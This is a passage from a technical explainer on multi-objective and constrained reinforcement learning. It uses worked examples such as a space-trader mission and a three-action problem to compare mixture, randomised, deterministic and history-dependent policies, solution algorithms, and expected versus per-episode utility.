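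In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the method to groups of agents that must agree on the multipliers. The constraint violation shrinks with more rounds of communication, smaller multiplier steps, a better-connected network or a more flexible class of policies.

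### Testing the case for reward history

Roijers and colleagues claim that policies that depend on past rewards can dominate those that don't, even when random policies are allowed. In their example, utility is the minimum of the two expected returns. An agent reaches a state having already received either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and can then choose between (4, 4) and (0, 5). They recommend choosing (0, 5) after (5, 0), for a total of (5, 5), and (4, 4) after (3, 3), for a total of (7, 7).

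They do not specify how likely each history is. The table assumes that they are equally likely.

| Rule | Total after (5, 0) | Total after (3, 3) | Expected return | Utility of expected return | Expected per-episode utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended rule | (5, 5) | (7, 7) | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 |
| Opposite rule | (9, 4) | (3, 8) | (6, 6) | 6 | 3.5 |
| Fair coin | (9, 4) or (5, 5) | (7, 7) or (3, 8) | (6, 6) | 6 | 4.75 |
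| Always (4, 4) | (9, 4) | (7, 7) | (8, 5.5) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Always (0, 5) | (5, 5) | (3, 8) | (4, 6.5) | 4 | 4 |

The recommended rule and a coin toss that ignores the history both have an expected return of (6, 6). So does the opposite rule, even though it makes both totals more lopsided. The expected return depends only on the overall probability of choosing (4, 4), and using the history is just one way to choose it half the time. If (5, 0) has probability q instead of 1/2, an agent that ignores the history can match the recommended rule's expected return by choosing (4, 4) with probability 1 − q.

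The example therefore does not support the claim when random policies are allowed. No other discounted example with finitely many states and actions could support it, because a policy that randomises at each step can match the value vector of any history-dependent policy. If the agent may not randomise, using the history raises the score from 5.5 to 6. Hayes and colleagues also suggest conditioning on past rewards, citing White's 1982 paper. But the rewards in the three-action problem adapted from that paper are not random, so an agent that knows its schedule learns nothing from them.

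Under expected per-episode utility, an agent that uses its reward history can score higher than one that only randomises. The recommended rule scores 6, and the best policy that ignores the history scores 5.5. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example with a larger gap. The agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and then chooses between the same two rewards. An agent that chooses whichever it has not yet received always ends with (4, 4), so its expected per-episode utility is 4. Without the history, it makes the wrong choice half the time and scores 2. Under the utility of expected returns, choosing by coin toss without the history would also score 4.

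Mertens and colleagues consider the practical case of three employees who work with toxic substances. If harm depends on each person's total dose over a month, the employer should track the doses and give safer tasks to anyone who has already had a high exposure. Assigning tasks at random could equalise the expected doses, but it could not adjust for a week in which one employee happened to receive a high dose.

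### Rewards after deployment

An agent that switches according to past rewards has to keep observing its rewards after training. Vamplew and Foale point out that this may be difficult for robots whose training rewards come from thermal cameras or motion-capture equipment that is unavailable where they later work. Mixture policies, schedules and per-step randomisation don't require the agent to observe rewards after training.

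One solution is to train a model to predict the rewards, but its predictions may leave out information the agent needs. In Vamplew and Foale's example, the model would predict (2, 2) for the first reward, the average of (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the agent would again score only 2. They add a safe alternative that always gives a total of (3, 3), which is the best choice for an agent that has only predictions but not for one that observes the real rewards. They therefore recommend training with predicted rewards if the agent will have to rely on predictions later.

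Predictions would have a similar effect on the steering trader. If the trader counts every TI mission as 0.85 successes instead of checking the result, each TI mission adds 0.03 to the shortfall and each II mission removes 0.12. The trader soon starts flying four TI missions for every II mission, which is the original rotation, and no longer corrects for bad luck or a faulty teleporter.

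## How are these policies computed and learned?

Space Traders has only nine fixed policies, so we could list them all and pick out TI and II by hand. A problem with ten states and three actions in each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 fixed policies, and most real problems have far too many to list. How hard it is to find the best policy then depends mainly on whether the agent may randomise. Standard optimisation methods work well when it may, but without randomisation even finding a fixed policy that satisfies two constraints can be intractable.

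### Optimising the occupancy measure

The occupancy measure ν(s, a) determines a policy's value vector, and the possible occupancy measures are exactly the non-negative solutions of the linear equations for the states. To find the best random policy, we can therefore solve the following problem:

maximise u(Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a))

subject to Σ ν(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ ν(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s, and ν(s, a) ≥ 0.

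The first sum runs over all states and actions, the second over the actions in s, and the third over all previous states and actions. If u is concave, this is a concave programme, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall.

The three-action problem has one state, so the discounted numbers of times the agent takes the three actions, x₁, x₂ and x₃, must add up to 10 at γ = 0.9. With the minimum as the utility, we maximise the smaller of 3x₁ + x₃ and 3x₂ + x₃. These add up to 30 − x₃, so the smaller is at most 15 − x₃/2. The best solution is x₃ = 0 and x₁ = x₂ = 5, with a utility of 15. We get the policy by dividing each number by the total for its state, which gives a₁ and a₂ a probability of 5/10 each.

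In the stay-or-leave problem, let x be the discounted number of stays. The equation for state A gives a discounted number of departures of 1 − 0.1x, and the value vector is (x, 10 − x). The smaller component is largest at x = 5, where the discounted counts are 0.5 departures and 5.5 visits to A. The programme thus gives a leaving probability of 0.5/5.5 = 1/11 without needing the even mixture as an input.

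The variables have to be occupancy measures because values are not concave in a policy's action probabilities, as Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. For example, averaging the action probabilities of never leaving A and leaving at once gives a policy that leaves with probability 0.5 at every visit, which is worth (0.91, 9.09), whereas averaging their occupancy measures gives a policy worth (5, 5).

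With a single discount factor, the problem is a linear programme when utility is the minimum of the expected returns, or when the objective and constraints are linear. It can then be solved in polynomial time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a theorem by Feinberg from 2000 about problems with m states and 2m − 1 constraints, each with its own discount factor. For these problems, even checking whether any policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case.

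Machine learning researchers call the general problem "concave utility reinforcement learning", which also covers utilities that are not functions of a value vector, such as how evenly an agent explores its environment or how closely it imitates an expert. *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Marin Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the agent does not know the transition probabilities and the utility function may change between episodes. The algorithm estimates the probabilities from experience, gives a bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried, and changes the policy in small steps. Over T episodes, its excess loss over any policy chosen in advance grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average excess per episode falls about tenfold when T increases a hundredfold.

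### Finding the vertices first

A planner can also find the vertices of the hull first and choose the mixing probabilities afterwards. Each vertex is the best policy for some weighted sum of the objectives, so any single-objective method can find it. The planner only has to choose which weights to try, and with two objectives it can calculate them from the vertices already found.

In Space Traders, the most reliable policy is II, at (1, −22), and the fastest is TT, at (0.7225, 0). These two tie if one unit of success is worth 22/0.2775, or about 79.3, units of time. Solving the single-objective problem with this weight gives TI, which scores 58.9 against 57.3 for the other two, so TI is a new vertex. The planner then repeats the test for II and TI, which tie at a weight of 90, and for TI and TT, which tie at about 66.7. No policy scores higher in either case, so the search ends after five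 single-objective problems. In general, finding k vertices this way takes 2k − 1 such problems.

The second stage is the earlier calculation that gives II a probability of 0.2. If the threshold changes, the planner has to repeat only this step.

Vamplew, Dazeley, Barker and Kelarev proposed two methods of this general kind in 2009 and reported that the mixtures matched users' preferences better than deterministic policies could.

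### Frank–Wolfe methods

With many objectives, the hull can have an enormous number of vertices, most of them irrelevant to a given utility function. The Frank–Wolfe method, a general technique for concave programmes, looks only for the vertices it needs:

1. Start with any fixed policy and its value vector v.
2. Compute the gradient of u at v, which shows how much a small gain on each objective is worth at the moment.
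3. Use these numbers as weights and find the best fixed policy for the weighted sum.
4. Move v part of the way towards that policy's value vector, and repeat from step 2.

The vector v is always a weighted average of the value vectors found so far, so the output is a mixture policy. The table shows the method on the three-action problem with u = log x₁ + log x₂, which ranks vectors the same way as the geometric mean. The weights on the two objectives are 1/x₁ and 1/x₂, and the average gives every policy found so far an equal share.

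| Policies in the average | Latest policy | Value vector | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always a₃ | (10, 10) | 10 |
| 2 | always a₁ | (20, 5) | 10 |
| 3 | always a₂ | (13.3, 13.3) | 13.3 |
| 4 | always a₁ | (17.5, 10) | 13.2 |
| 5 | always a₂ | (14, 14) | 14 |
| 101 | always a₂ | (14.95, 14.95) | 14.95 |

The method never selects "always a₃" again, but it takes many steps to reduce the weight of that first choice in the mixture. A common improvement is to recompute the best mixing probabilities each time the method finds a new policy. Here that would give (15, 15) as soon as the method had found both "always a₁" and "always a₂".

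The usual guarantee requires a smooth utility, and the minimum is not smooth. Its gradient puts all the weight on whichever objective has the lower expected return. If the problem also includes a₄, with a reward of (2, 2), always taking a₄ is the best policy and scores 20. But always taking a₁ is better for the first objective alone, and always taking a₂ is better for the second, so the method keeps adding these two policies and approaches (15, 15). A smooth approximation, such as a p-mean with a strongly negative p, avoids this because it gives the objectives similar weights when their expected returns are nearly equal.

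### Why the right multiplier is not enough

Many algorithms for constrained problems use Lagrange multipliers, like those in the three-region example. With a multiplier λ as the price of reliability, the trader's problem is to maximise

λ × (success rate − 0.88) − time.

The optimal multiplier is λ = 90, the weight at which TI and II tie. A trader who runs an ordinary learning algorithm with this multiplier may therefore get TI, which fails the constraint, or II, which takes almost twice as long as the best mixture. Other multipliers don't single out the best mixture either, because TI is strictly better than II below 90 and strictly worse above it.

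Ding, Zhang and colleagues call this mistake the "scalarization fallacy". *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares it to rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move with equal probability, every strategy does equally well on average, even always playing rock. But an opponent who can respond will exploit a player who always plays rock, and only the evenly random strategy is safe. Similarly, the solution to a constrained problem has to remain good when the multiplier can change in response.

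Primal-dual methods treat the problem as such a game and repeatedly update the policy and the multiplier in response to each other. Suppose the trader finds the best policy each time and then raises λ by 100 times the shortfall from 88%, or lowers it by 100 times the excess. Starting from λ = 79, the best policy is TI, which falls short by 0.03, so λ rises to 82. It then rises to 85, 88 and 91, where II becomes the best policy. II exceeds the requirement by 0.12, so λ falls back to 79 and the cycle repeats.

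Each cycle contains four rounds of TI and one of II, exactly the proportions in the optimal mixture. Smaller adjustments to λ would keep it closer to 90, but the policy would still switch back and forth. Practical algorithms change the policy gradually instead of solving for the best one each time, and they can oscillate too. Theorists have therefore usually proved guarantees for a mixture that picks one of the policies from training at random. The mixture can satisfy a constraint even when many of those policies violate it.

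Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that such a mixture requires storing every policy from training, and that practitioners normally deploy the final policy instead. The mixture's guarantee then doesn't apply to the policy they deploy. If the trader stopped training at a random moment and kept the latest policy, it would be TI four times out of five, with a success rate of 85%.

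A planner could avoid storing every policy by converting the mixture into a single policy that randomises at every step, but this requires the policies' occupancy measures, which are hard to estimate in large problems. Averaging the policies' action probabilities instead can give different expected returns from the mixture, as the stay-or-leave problem shows.

### Making the final policy reliable

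Last-iterate methods change the training so that the final policy itself approaches the optimum. Most of them add a small bonus for randomness, equal to a constant τ times the entropy of the action probabilities. The bonus breaks ties between policies, so each multiplier has a single best policy, which changes smoothly with the multiplier.

Suppose the trader always returns by the indirect route and chooses only between teleportation and the indirect route on the way out. With the bonus, the best policy selects II with probability

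1/(1 + exp((13.5 − 0.15λ)/τ)).

At τ = 1, this equals 0.2 when λ is about 80.8. If λ is lower, the trader chooses II too rarely and λ rises. If λ is higher, it falls. With small enough adjustments, the process therefore settles on the right probability.

The bonus also encourages choices that an optimal policy would avoid. If the direct route were available, the trader would sometimes take it merely to be less predictable. A smaller τ reduces this error but makes the policy more sensitive to the multiplier. At τ = 0.1, the right multiplier is about 89.1, and using 90 instead raises the probability of II from 0.2 to 0.5.

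Ding, Zhang and colleagues proposed two methods that update the policy and the multiplier at the same time. The first adds an entropy bonus and a similar term that stabilises the multiplier. The second uses "optimistic" updates, which dampen the oscillation by anticipating the next change. They also showed that tightening the constraint slightly during training can ensure that the final policy satisfies the original constraint.

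These guarantees are weaker than they may sound. Lu, Lin and colleagues compare methods by how many policy updates they need as the permitted error ε shrinks. For the first method of Ding, Zhang and colleagues, the bound on this number is roughly proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 64. The bound also assumes that an episode can start in any state, which is false in Space Traders, where every mission starts on the same planet. The second method's bound grows much more slowly as ε shrinks, but it depends on constants that may be arbitrarily large.

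Lu, Lin and colleagues remove the assumption about starting states. If their algorithm starts from a good enough policy and makes K policy updates for each change in the multiplier, the bound is roughly proportional to 1/ε raised to the power 2 + 3/2ᴷ. With one update the power is 3.5, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 11. As K grows, the power approaches 2 and the factor approaches 4. The final result is a single policy that in general still chooses actions at random, so there is no need to store the other policies.

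### Why deterministic policies are harder to find

Without randomisation, the planner cannot move smoothly between fixed policies. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses Hamiltonian cycles to show how hard this makes the problem. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start, and deciding whether a network has one is a classic hard problem.

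The proof turns any network of N points into an MDP. The points are the states, the links leaving a point are the actions, and the agent earns 1 whenever it leaves the starting point. A fixed policy always takes the same link from each point, so it either never returns to the start and earns 1 in total, or returns every m steps and earns 1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ). A policy that earns exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ) must therefore return every N steps. It cannot visit any point twice on the way, because it would then repeat the same loop forever without reaching the start, so its path visits all N points once and is a Hamiltonian cycle.

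A lower and an upper bound can together require exactly this return. So an algorithm that could always tell whether some fixed policy satisfies two constraints could also tell whether any given network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

Randomisation removes the difficulty by relaxing the question. With four points and γ = 1/2, a Hamiltonian cycle earns 16/15, a loop through three points earns 8/7, and never returning earns 1. A mixture that follows the loop with probability 7/15 and otherwise never returns therefore earns 16/15 on average. The linear programme would accept this mixture whether or not the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

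### Carrying a demand forward

Approximate solutions are sometimes possible. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) considers an agent that maximises its expected reward over a fixed number of steps while keeping an expected cost within a budget. The method reverses the problem and minimises the expected cost of achieving a given expected reward. The agent keeps track of the expected reward it still needs, called its demand. At each step, it chooses an action and assigns a new demand to each possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of the new demands is at least the old demand.

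The trader's problem already has the reversed form, since the aim is to minimise time while succeeding with probability at least 0.88. Teleporting out succeeds with probability 0.85, so it cannot meet this requirement however safe the return journey is. Travelling out directly succeeds with probability 0.9, so the return must succeed with probability at least 0.88/0.9, or about 0.98. Only the indirect route is that safe, and the total time is 14.5 units. If the trader travels out indirectly, the required probability for the return is still 0.88, so the faster direct route is safe enough, but the total time is 19.9 units. The trader therefore chooses DI (direct out, indirect back), the best deterministic policy.

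With many possible next states, dividing up the demand is as hard as the knapsack problem, in which a packer chooses items of different weights and values for a bag of limited size. McMahan deals with this by considering the next states one at a time and rounding the demands to a grid. If any deterministic policy satisfies the budget, the method finds one that also does, with an expected reward within ε of the best possible. For H steps, S states, A actions and rewards no larger than r, the running time is at most proportional to

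H⁷S⁵Ar³/ε³.

This bound is polynomial but still grows quickly, since doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 128. The guarantee also requires the largest reward to be at most polynomial in the size of the problem. A second version instead guarantees a percentage of the best reward and requires nonnegative rewards.

The method handles only one constraint of this kind. With two, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard, like the Hamiltonian-cycle problem. The resulting policies may also need memory, because the requirement in a state can depend on how the agent got there.

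An older approach also uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. In *Non-randomized policies for constrained Markov decision processes* (2007), Chen and Feinberg construct optimal deterministic policies for problems with discounted costs, and show that the solutions to finite problems converge to the solution to the infinite problem as the number of steps grows.

### Dynamic programming with vectors

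White's 1982 work, the source of the three-action problem, extended dynamic programming to sets of vectors. For each state, the planner keeps every vector that no other vector dominates, rather than a single best value. It then works backwards, combining each action's reward with each vector kept for the states that may follow.

These sets can grow quickly. The three-action problem has nine possible action sequences over two steps. At γ = 0.9, taking a₁ and then a₂ gives (3, 2.7), which dominates the (1.9, 1.9) from taking a₃ twice. None of the other eight sequences is dominated, so the planner has to keep them all.

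A subtler problem is that a solution of the backward equations may not belong to any policy that depends only on the state and the time. It always does in an ordinary MDP, but *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-values Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) reports that Mifrani found this to be false for vectors. Suppose, for example, that chance sends an agent to state x or state y with equal probability, and both lead to state z, where the agent chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The equations allow x to use the value (4, 0) and y to use (0, 4), for an average of (2, 2). But a deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the time must make the same choice in z either way, so it yields (4, 0) or (0, 4). To achieve (2, 2), the agent must remember where it came from or toss a coin.

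Mifrani and Noll replace the equations with a linear programme that has several objectives. They prove that its undominated vertices correspond to the deterministic policies that no policy dominates, and give an algorithm that lists them all. The comparison includes random policies, so the list is useful for finding the base policies of a mixture, but it can omit the best choice for an agent that is not allowed to randomise. In Space Traders, the list would leave out DI because a mixture of TI and II dominates it.

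### Learning the best deterministic policy in Space Traders

Many multi-objective learning algorithms extend Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. The multi-objective version stores a vector for each action, adds the rewards expected so far in the episode, and applies the utility function to the total. In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) tested how often this approach finds the best deterministic policy in Space Traders. Each experiment had 20 independent runs of 20,000 episodes.

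Standard Q-learning found DI in only one run. The reward for success arrives at the end of the mission, so when the trader reaches the second planet, the learner has no record of the risk it took on the way. It therefore applies the 88% threshold to the return journey alone. The direct route back succeeds 90% of the time and is faster than the indirect one, so the learner always chooses it. With a direct return, only ID meets the threshold overall, and most runs ended with that policy. A learner that carried a demand forward could learn to follow a risky outward journey with a safe return.

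Ding and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They changed the reward so that a failure on either journey immediately costs 1, which records the risk of the outward journey.
- They gave the learner statistics about the episodes in which it never reaches its current state.
- They let the learner choose one of the nine complete policies at the start of each mission and estimate only their overall values.

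They also tested each method with a learning rate that gradually falls to zero, so that the estimates settle. The table shows how many runs out of 20 ended with the best deterministic policy.

| Method | Environment | Best policy | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | original | DI | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty for failure | original journeys | DI | 10 | 20 |
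| Penalty for failure | extra state on the direct outward route | DI | 0 | 0 |
| Added statistics | original | DI | 15 | 20 |
| Added statistics | time costs of the two journeys swapped | ID | 0 | 0 |

The first two remedies work in the original problem but not after a small change. The extra state delays the penalty, so the learner again underestimates the risk when it makes its choice. The added statistics include episodes in which the learner was experimenting, which makes the second planet seem harder to reach than it is. With a falling learning rate, both methods settle on the same wrong policy in every run.

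Choosing between complete policies succeeded in all but one run across all versions of the environment when the learning rate fell. But this requires a separate estimate for every fixed policy, which is impossible in larger problems. Ding and colleagues also mention the K-learning algorithm, which usually finds the best policy by taking the whole history into account, but its memory use grows exponentially with the number of states. They suggest that methods that adjust the policy as a whole are more promising.

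The results with a constant learning rate of 0.01 show a second problem. Each new mission counts for 1% of the estimate, so for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.02, as large as DI's margin over the threshold. A few unlucky missions can therefore make DI seem unacceptable, and a few lucky ones can make TI seem reliable enough.

A trader who may randomise avoids most of these difficulties, because ordinary single-objective learning can find TI and II. Estimation errors also matter less. If the trader overestimates TI's success rate as 86%, the calculated share of II missions falls from 20% to 14%, and the true overall success rate is 87.1%. A deterministic learner that mistakenly accepts TI succeeds on only 85% of missions.

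### Planning for results that are good enough

All of these methods are designed to maximise something. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) instead let the user specify a set of acceptable expected totals, called an aspiration set. One of their examples is buying ten pieces of fruit, in any combination of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. They argue that an agent with no incentive to go beyond what is acceptable is less likely to take extreme actions or exploit mistakes in how its goals were specified.

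The aspiration set must be convex, which suits concave utilities because if two value vectors both have a utility of at least c, so does every mixture of them. In the three-action problem, for example, a user could ask for at least 12 on both objectives, and the agent could accept (13, 13) instead of (15, 15).

With d measures of performance, the method first finds d + 1 fixed policies whose value vectors surround an acceptable point. It computes what each policy would achieve from every state. The agent then carries its aspiration from step to step, much as McMahan's agent carries a demand, and adjusts it to what is still achievable.

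Suppose the trader aims for a success rate of exactly 90% and does not care about time. After travelling out directly, the trader has to return by the indirect route to reach 90%. After travelling out indirectly, the trader can either return directly, or teleport with probability 2/3 and otherwise take the indirect route, since 2/3 × 0.85 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.9.

Dima and colleagues propose using this freedom to make the agent safer. The agent could prefer actions that resemble those of a trusted default policy, or avoid states from which a malfunction could make the environment very unpredictable. It could also prefer actions that reduce the total's variance, which the aspiration does not restrict.

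The preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions. Finding the d + 1 surrounding policies could take longer, but in experiments with random environments the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to d. The method assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities and can never return to a state it has left. Any process with a deadline can meet the second condition if the state includes the time, but this increases the number of states.

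## What happens in a single episode?

All of these methods choose a policy by its value vector, which does not show how much the policy's returns vary between episodes. In the three-action problem, tossing a coin once and tossing it at every step both have the value vector (15, 15), but with a single toss no episode returns anything close to that.

### Four policies in the three-action problem

At γ = 0.9, the even mixture of always a₁ and always a₂ returns (30, 0) in half of its episodes and (0, 30) in the other half. The smaller entry is 0 in both cases, so the mixture's expected per-episode utility is 0.

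With a fair coin toss at every step, let xₜ be 1 if the coin selects a₁ at step t and 0 if it selects a₂. The return on the first objective is

R₁ = 3(x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + …).

Each xₜ has a variance of 1/4 and the tosses are independent, so the variance of R₁ is

9 × 1/4 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 2.25/(1 − γ²) = 11.84,

and its standard deviation is 3.44. The two returns always add up to 30, so whatever one objective gains above 15, the other loses. The smaller return is therefore 15 − |R₁ − 15|. The average of |R₁ − 15| is about 2.77, which gives an expected per-episode utility of about 12.2.

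Alternation and always taking a₃ involve no chance, so each has the same return in every episode.

| Policy | Return in one episode | Utility of expected return | Expected per-episode utility | Episodes with at least 10 on both objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture | (30, 0) or (0, 30) | 15 | 0 | none |
| Coin toss at every step | around (15, 15), standard deviation 3.4 | 15 | 12.2 | about 85% |
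| Alternation | (15.79, 14.21) | 14.21 | 14.21 | all |
| Always a₃ | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 | all |

The even mixture ties for best when utility is applied to expected returns, but its utility in every episode is 0. No policy could do worse, because the rewards are never negative, so the minimum can't be below 0.

Even the occupancy measure does not reveal this difference, because it is the same for the mixture and the coin toss at every step.

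The size of the difference depends on the utility function. The geometric mean penalises small imbalances less than the minimum does, so tossing a coin at every step scores about 14.6 per episode under the geometric mean, while the mixture still scores 0.

The two criteria don't have to conflict in this problem. A schedule that splits the discounted weight evenly returns (15, 15) every time, so it scores 15 on both criteria. The trader can't do this, because a mission has only one outward journey.

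### Three kinds of guarantee

Suppose a user asks for at least 14 on both objectives. This could mean three different things.

An average guarantee is a bound on the expected return, where the expectation covers both the policy's random choice and the environment's randomness. The even mixture satisfies the request in this sense because its value vector is (15, 15).

A conditional guarantee is a bound on the expected return that still holds once we know which policy the agent has drawn, or which branch of the problem it has reached. The mixture does not provide one, because if the coin selects the policy "always a₁", the expected return is (30, 0).

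A per-episode guarantee bounds the return the agent actually obtains, either in every episode or in all but a stated share of them. Alternation meets the user's request in every episode. Tossing a coin at every step meets it in fewer than a quarter of episodes, although it returns at least 8.3 on both objectives in about 95% of all episodes.

A bound that holds in every episode also holds conditionally and on average, but the converse is false. For a conditional guarantee, we have to specify what is known. When the agent tosses a coin at every step, the expected return is (15, 15) before the first toss and either (16.5, 13.5) or (13.5, 16.5) after it. The user's request for 14 therefore fails as soon as we condition on one toss.

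The three-action problem has no randomness of its own, so once the mixture has drawn a policy, its expected return and its actual return are the same. An example that Vamplew and colleagues take from Bryce and colleagues separates the two. An agent pays 1 to act, and chance then sends it to a rare branch with probability 0.2 or a common branch with probability 0.8. It has two options in each:

| Branch | Option | Cost | Probability of success |
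|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | expensive | 50 | 1 |
| Rare | cheap | 10 | 0.5 |
| Common | expensive | 30 | 0.75 |
| Common | free | 0 | 0 |

The agent wants to minimise its expected cost while succeeding with probability at least 0.6. If that probability is averaged over both branches, the best deterministic plan takes the cheap option in the rare branch and the expensive one in the common branch. It succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7 and has an expected cost of 1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 27. If the probability has to be at least 0.6 in whichever branch the agent reaches, it must take the expensive option in both, and the expected cost rises to 35. No plan can guarantee success in every episode, because every option in the common branch fails at least a quarter of the time.

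Vamplew and colleagues describe the plan that costs 35 as the best one when the threshold applies to each episode. But an episode either succeeds or fails, so it has no success probability of its own. The plan instead meets a conditional guarantee.

### How many episodes make the average real?

Hayes and colleagues recommend the utility of expected returns when a user's utility comes from multiple executions of a policy, but this leaves open how many are enough. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, define a criterion that includes the number. In terms of returns, the agent runs n episodes, averages their returns and applies the utility function to that average. Its score is the expected value of the result:

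E[u((R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)/n)],

where Rᵢ is now the return vector of episode i. At n = 1, this is the expected per-episode utility. As n grows, it approaches the utility of expected returns.

If the agent uses the even mixture and tosses a new coin before each episode, its average return on each objective over n episodes has a standard deviation of 15/√n, so making the average ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many episodes. If the agent tosses a coin at every step instead, the standard deviation is 3.44/√n, and the return from one episode is typically as close to the expected return as the average over 19 episodes of the mixture.

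The agent could also alternate between the policies "always a₁" and "always a₂" from one episode to the next. The average return is then exactly (15, 15) after every second episode. The table shows the expected minimum of the average return under each method.

| Episodes | Mixture, new draw each time | Coin toss at every step | Alternation within episodes | Rotation between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
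| 1 | 0 | 12.2 | 14.21 | 0 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 13.6 | 14.21 | 15 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 14.1 | 14.21 | 15 |
| 100 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 14.21 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 14.21 | 15 |

The mixture needs 6 episodes to overtake always taking a₃ and about 230 to overtake alternation. An agent that will run only 100 episodes should therefore prefer alternation to the mixture, even though the mixture has the higher utility of expected return.

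After an odd number of episodes, n, rotation has an error of only 15/n. After 101 episodes, for example, the smaller average is 14.85. The mixture takes about 6,500 episodes to do as well.

Rotation removes the randomness in choosing a policy, but the environment is still random. Over 100 missions, a trader who draws II with probability 0.2 has an average time of 11.2 units with a standard deviation of 0.63. Rotating between four TI missions and one II mission halves the standard deviation to 0.32, because the number of slow II missions no longer varies. But rotation barely changes how much the success rate varies, and either way there is about a 42% chance that fewer than 88 of the 100 missions succeed. The steering trader avoids this shortfall by responding to failures.

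Sometimes even a thousand episodes is unrealistic. Mertens and colleagues apply the utility of expected returns to chronic exposure to toxic substances, which builds up over many months or years. In their example, an episode is one month of work, so twenty years at the same job contain 240 episodes. If the monthly doses are independent, the standard deviation of their average is still about 6% that of a single month's dose.

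### When episodes cannot be coordinated

To rotate between policies, the agent must take account of earlier episodes in each new one. *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi et al., 2023) compares three ways of running n episodes: one after another, in parallel with communication, and in parallel without it. In the first two cases, some deterministic policy with memory is optimal, because the n episodes can be treated as one long episode, or the parallel copies as one large agent. Without communication, the best policy generally has to randomise.

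The earlier choice between left and right shows why. Each option has a cost of 9 on one objective and 0 on the other. Suppose two copies of an agent make this choice, and the aim is to minimise the larger of the two average costs. If both copies follow the same deterministic rule, they make the same choice and the larger average is 9. If each tosses a coin, they choose differently half the time. The larger average is 4.5 when they do and 9 when they don't, so its expected value is 6.75. If they can communicate, they can always choose differently and get 4.5.

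The copies need to randomise only because they all follow the same policy. If an engineer could number them in advance, odd-numbered copies could go left and even-numbered copies could go right, without communicating or randomising.

The number of episodes can also affect which deterministic policy is best. Mutti and colleagues give an example in which the aim is to spread visits evenly over different places. A single agent does best by taking a route whose destination is certain. Several independent copies do better on a route where chance sends each one to one of two places, because this spreads them out.

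### The loss from assuming infinitely many episodes

Most algorithms for concave utilities optimise the expected return, as if the number of episodes were infinite. In their 2022 paper, Mutti and colleagues bound how much this can cost an agent that is judged on n episodes. They describe an episode by the share of time it spends in each of S states. The utility can be any function of these shares that changes by at most L times the total change in the shares. For episodes of T steps, they state that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

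4LT√(2S log(4T/δ)/n).

The argument compares the best policy for n episodes with the best policy for infinitely many:

1. For either policy, the score with n episodes differs from the score with infinitely many by at most L times the expected distance between the average shares over n episodes and their long-run values.
2. With infinitely many episodes, the second policy scores at least as high as the first. Its disadvantage with n episodes is therefore at most the sum of the two differences in step 1.
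3. Averages over n independent episodes approach their long-run values at a rate of 1/√n, so the loss shrinks at least that fast.

The rate is informative, but the constant is very loose. With L = 1, three states, six steps and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 146/√n. The shares can differ by at most 2 in total, so the loss cannot exceed 2, and the bound improves on that only when n exceeds about 5,300.

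A more direct estimate of step 3 gives a better bound. The expected error in one state's share is at most the standard deviation of that share in a single episode, divided by √n. These expected errors add up to at most √(S/n) over all states, so the loss is at most 2L√(S/n), or about 3.5/√n in the same example. This bound does not involve the probability δ and does not grow with the length of the episode.

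### Three experiments with one episode

An upper bound does not show that there is any loss, so Mutti and colleagues computed the best policy for a single episode in three very small problems and compared it with a policy optimised for infinitely many episodes. They ran each policy 1,000 times.

- In the exploration problem, the agent has six steps to visit three states as evenly as possible. The single-episode policy visits each state twice in every run. The other policy chooses at random in all three states, so some of its runs are uneven.
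- In the imitation problem, the agent has twelve steps to copy an expert who spends one third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. The single-episode policy matches these shares exactly in every run, and the other policy sometimes misses them.
- In the investment problem, the agent has five steps to choose between a safe asset and a risky one, and its utility depends on the worst 40% of outcomes. The single-episode policy responds to its luck so far and performs significantly better than the other policy, which cannot.

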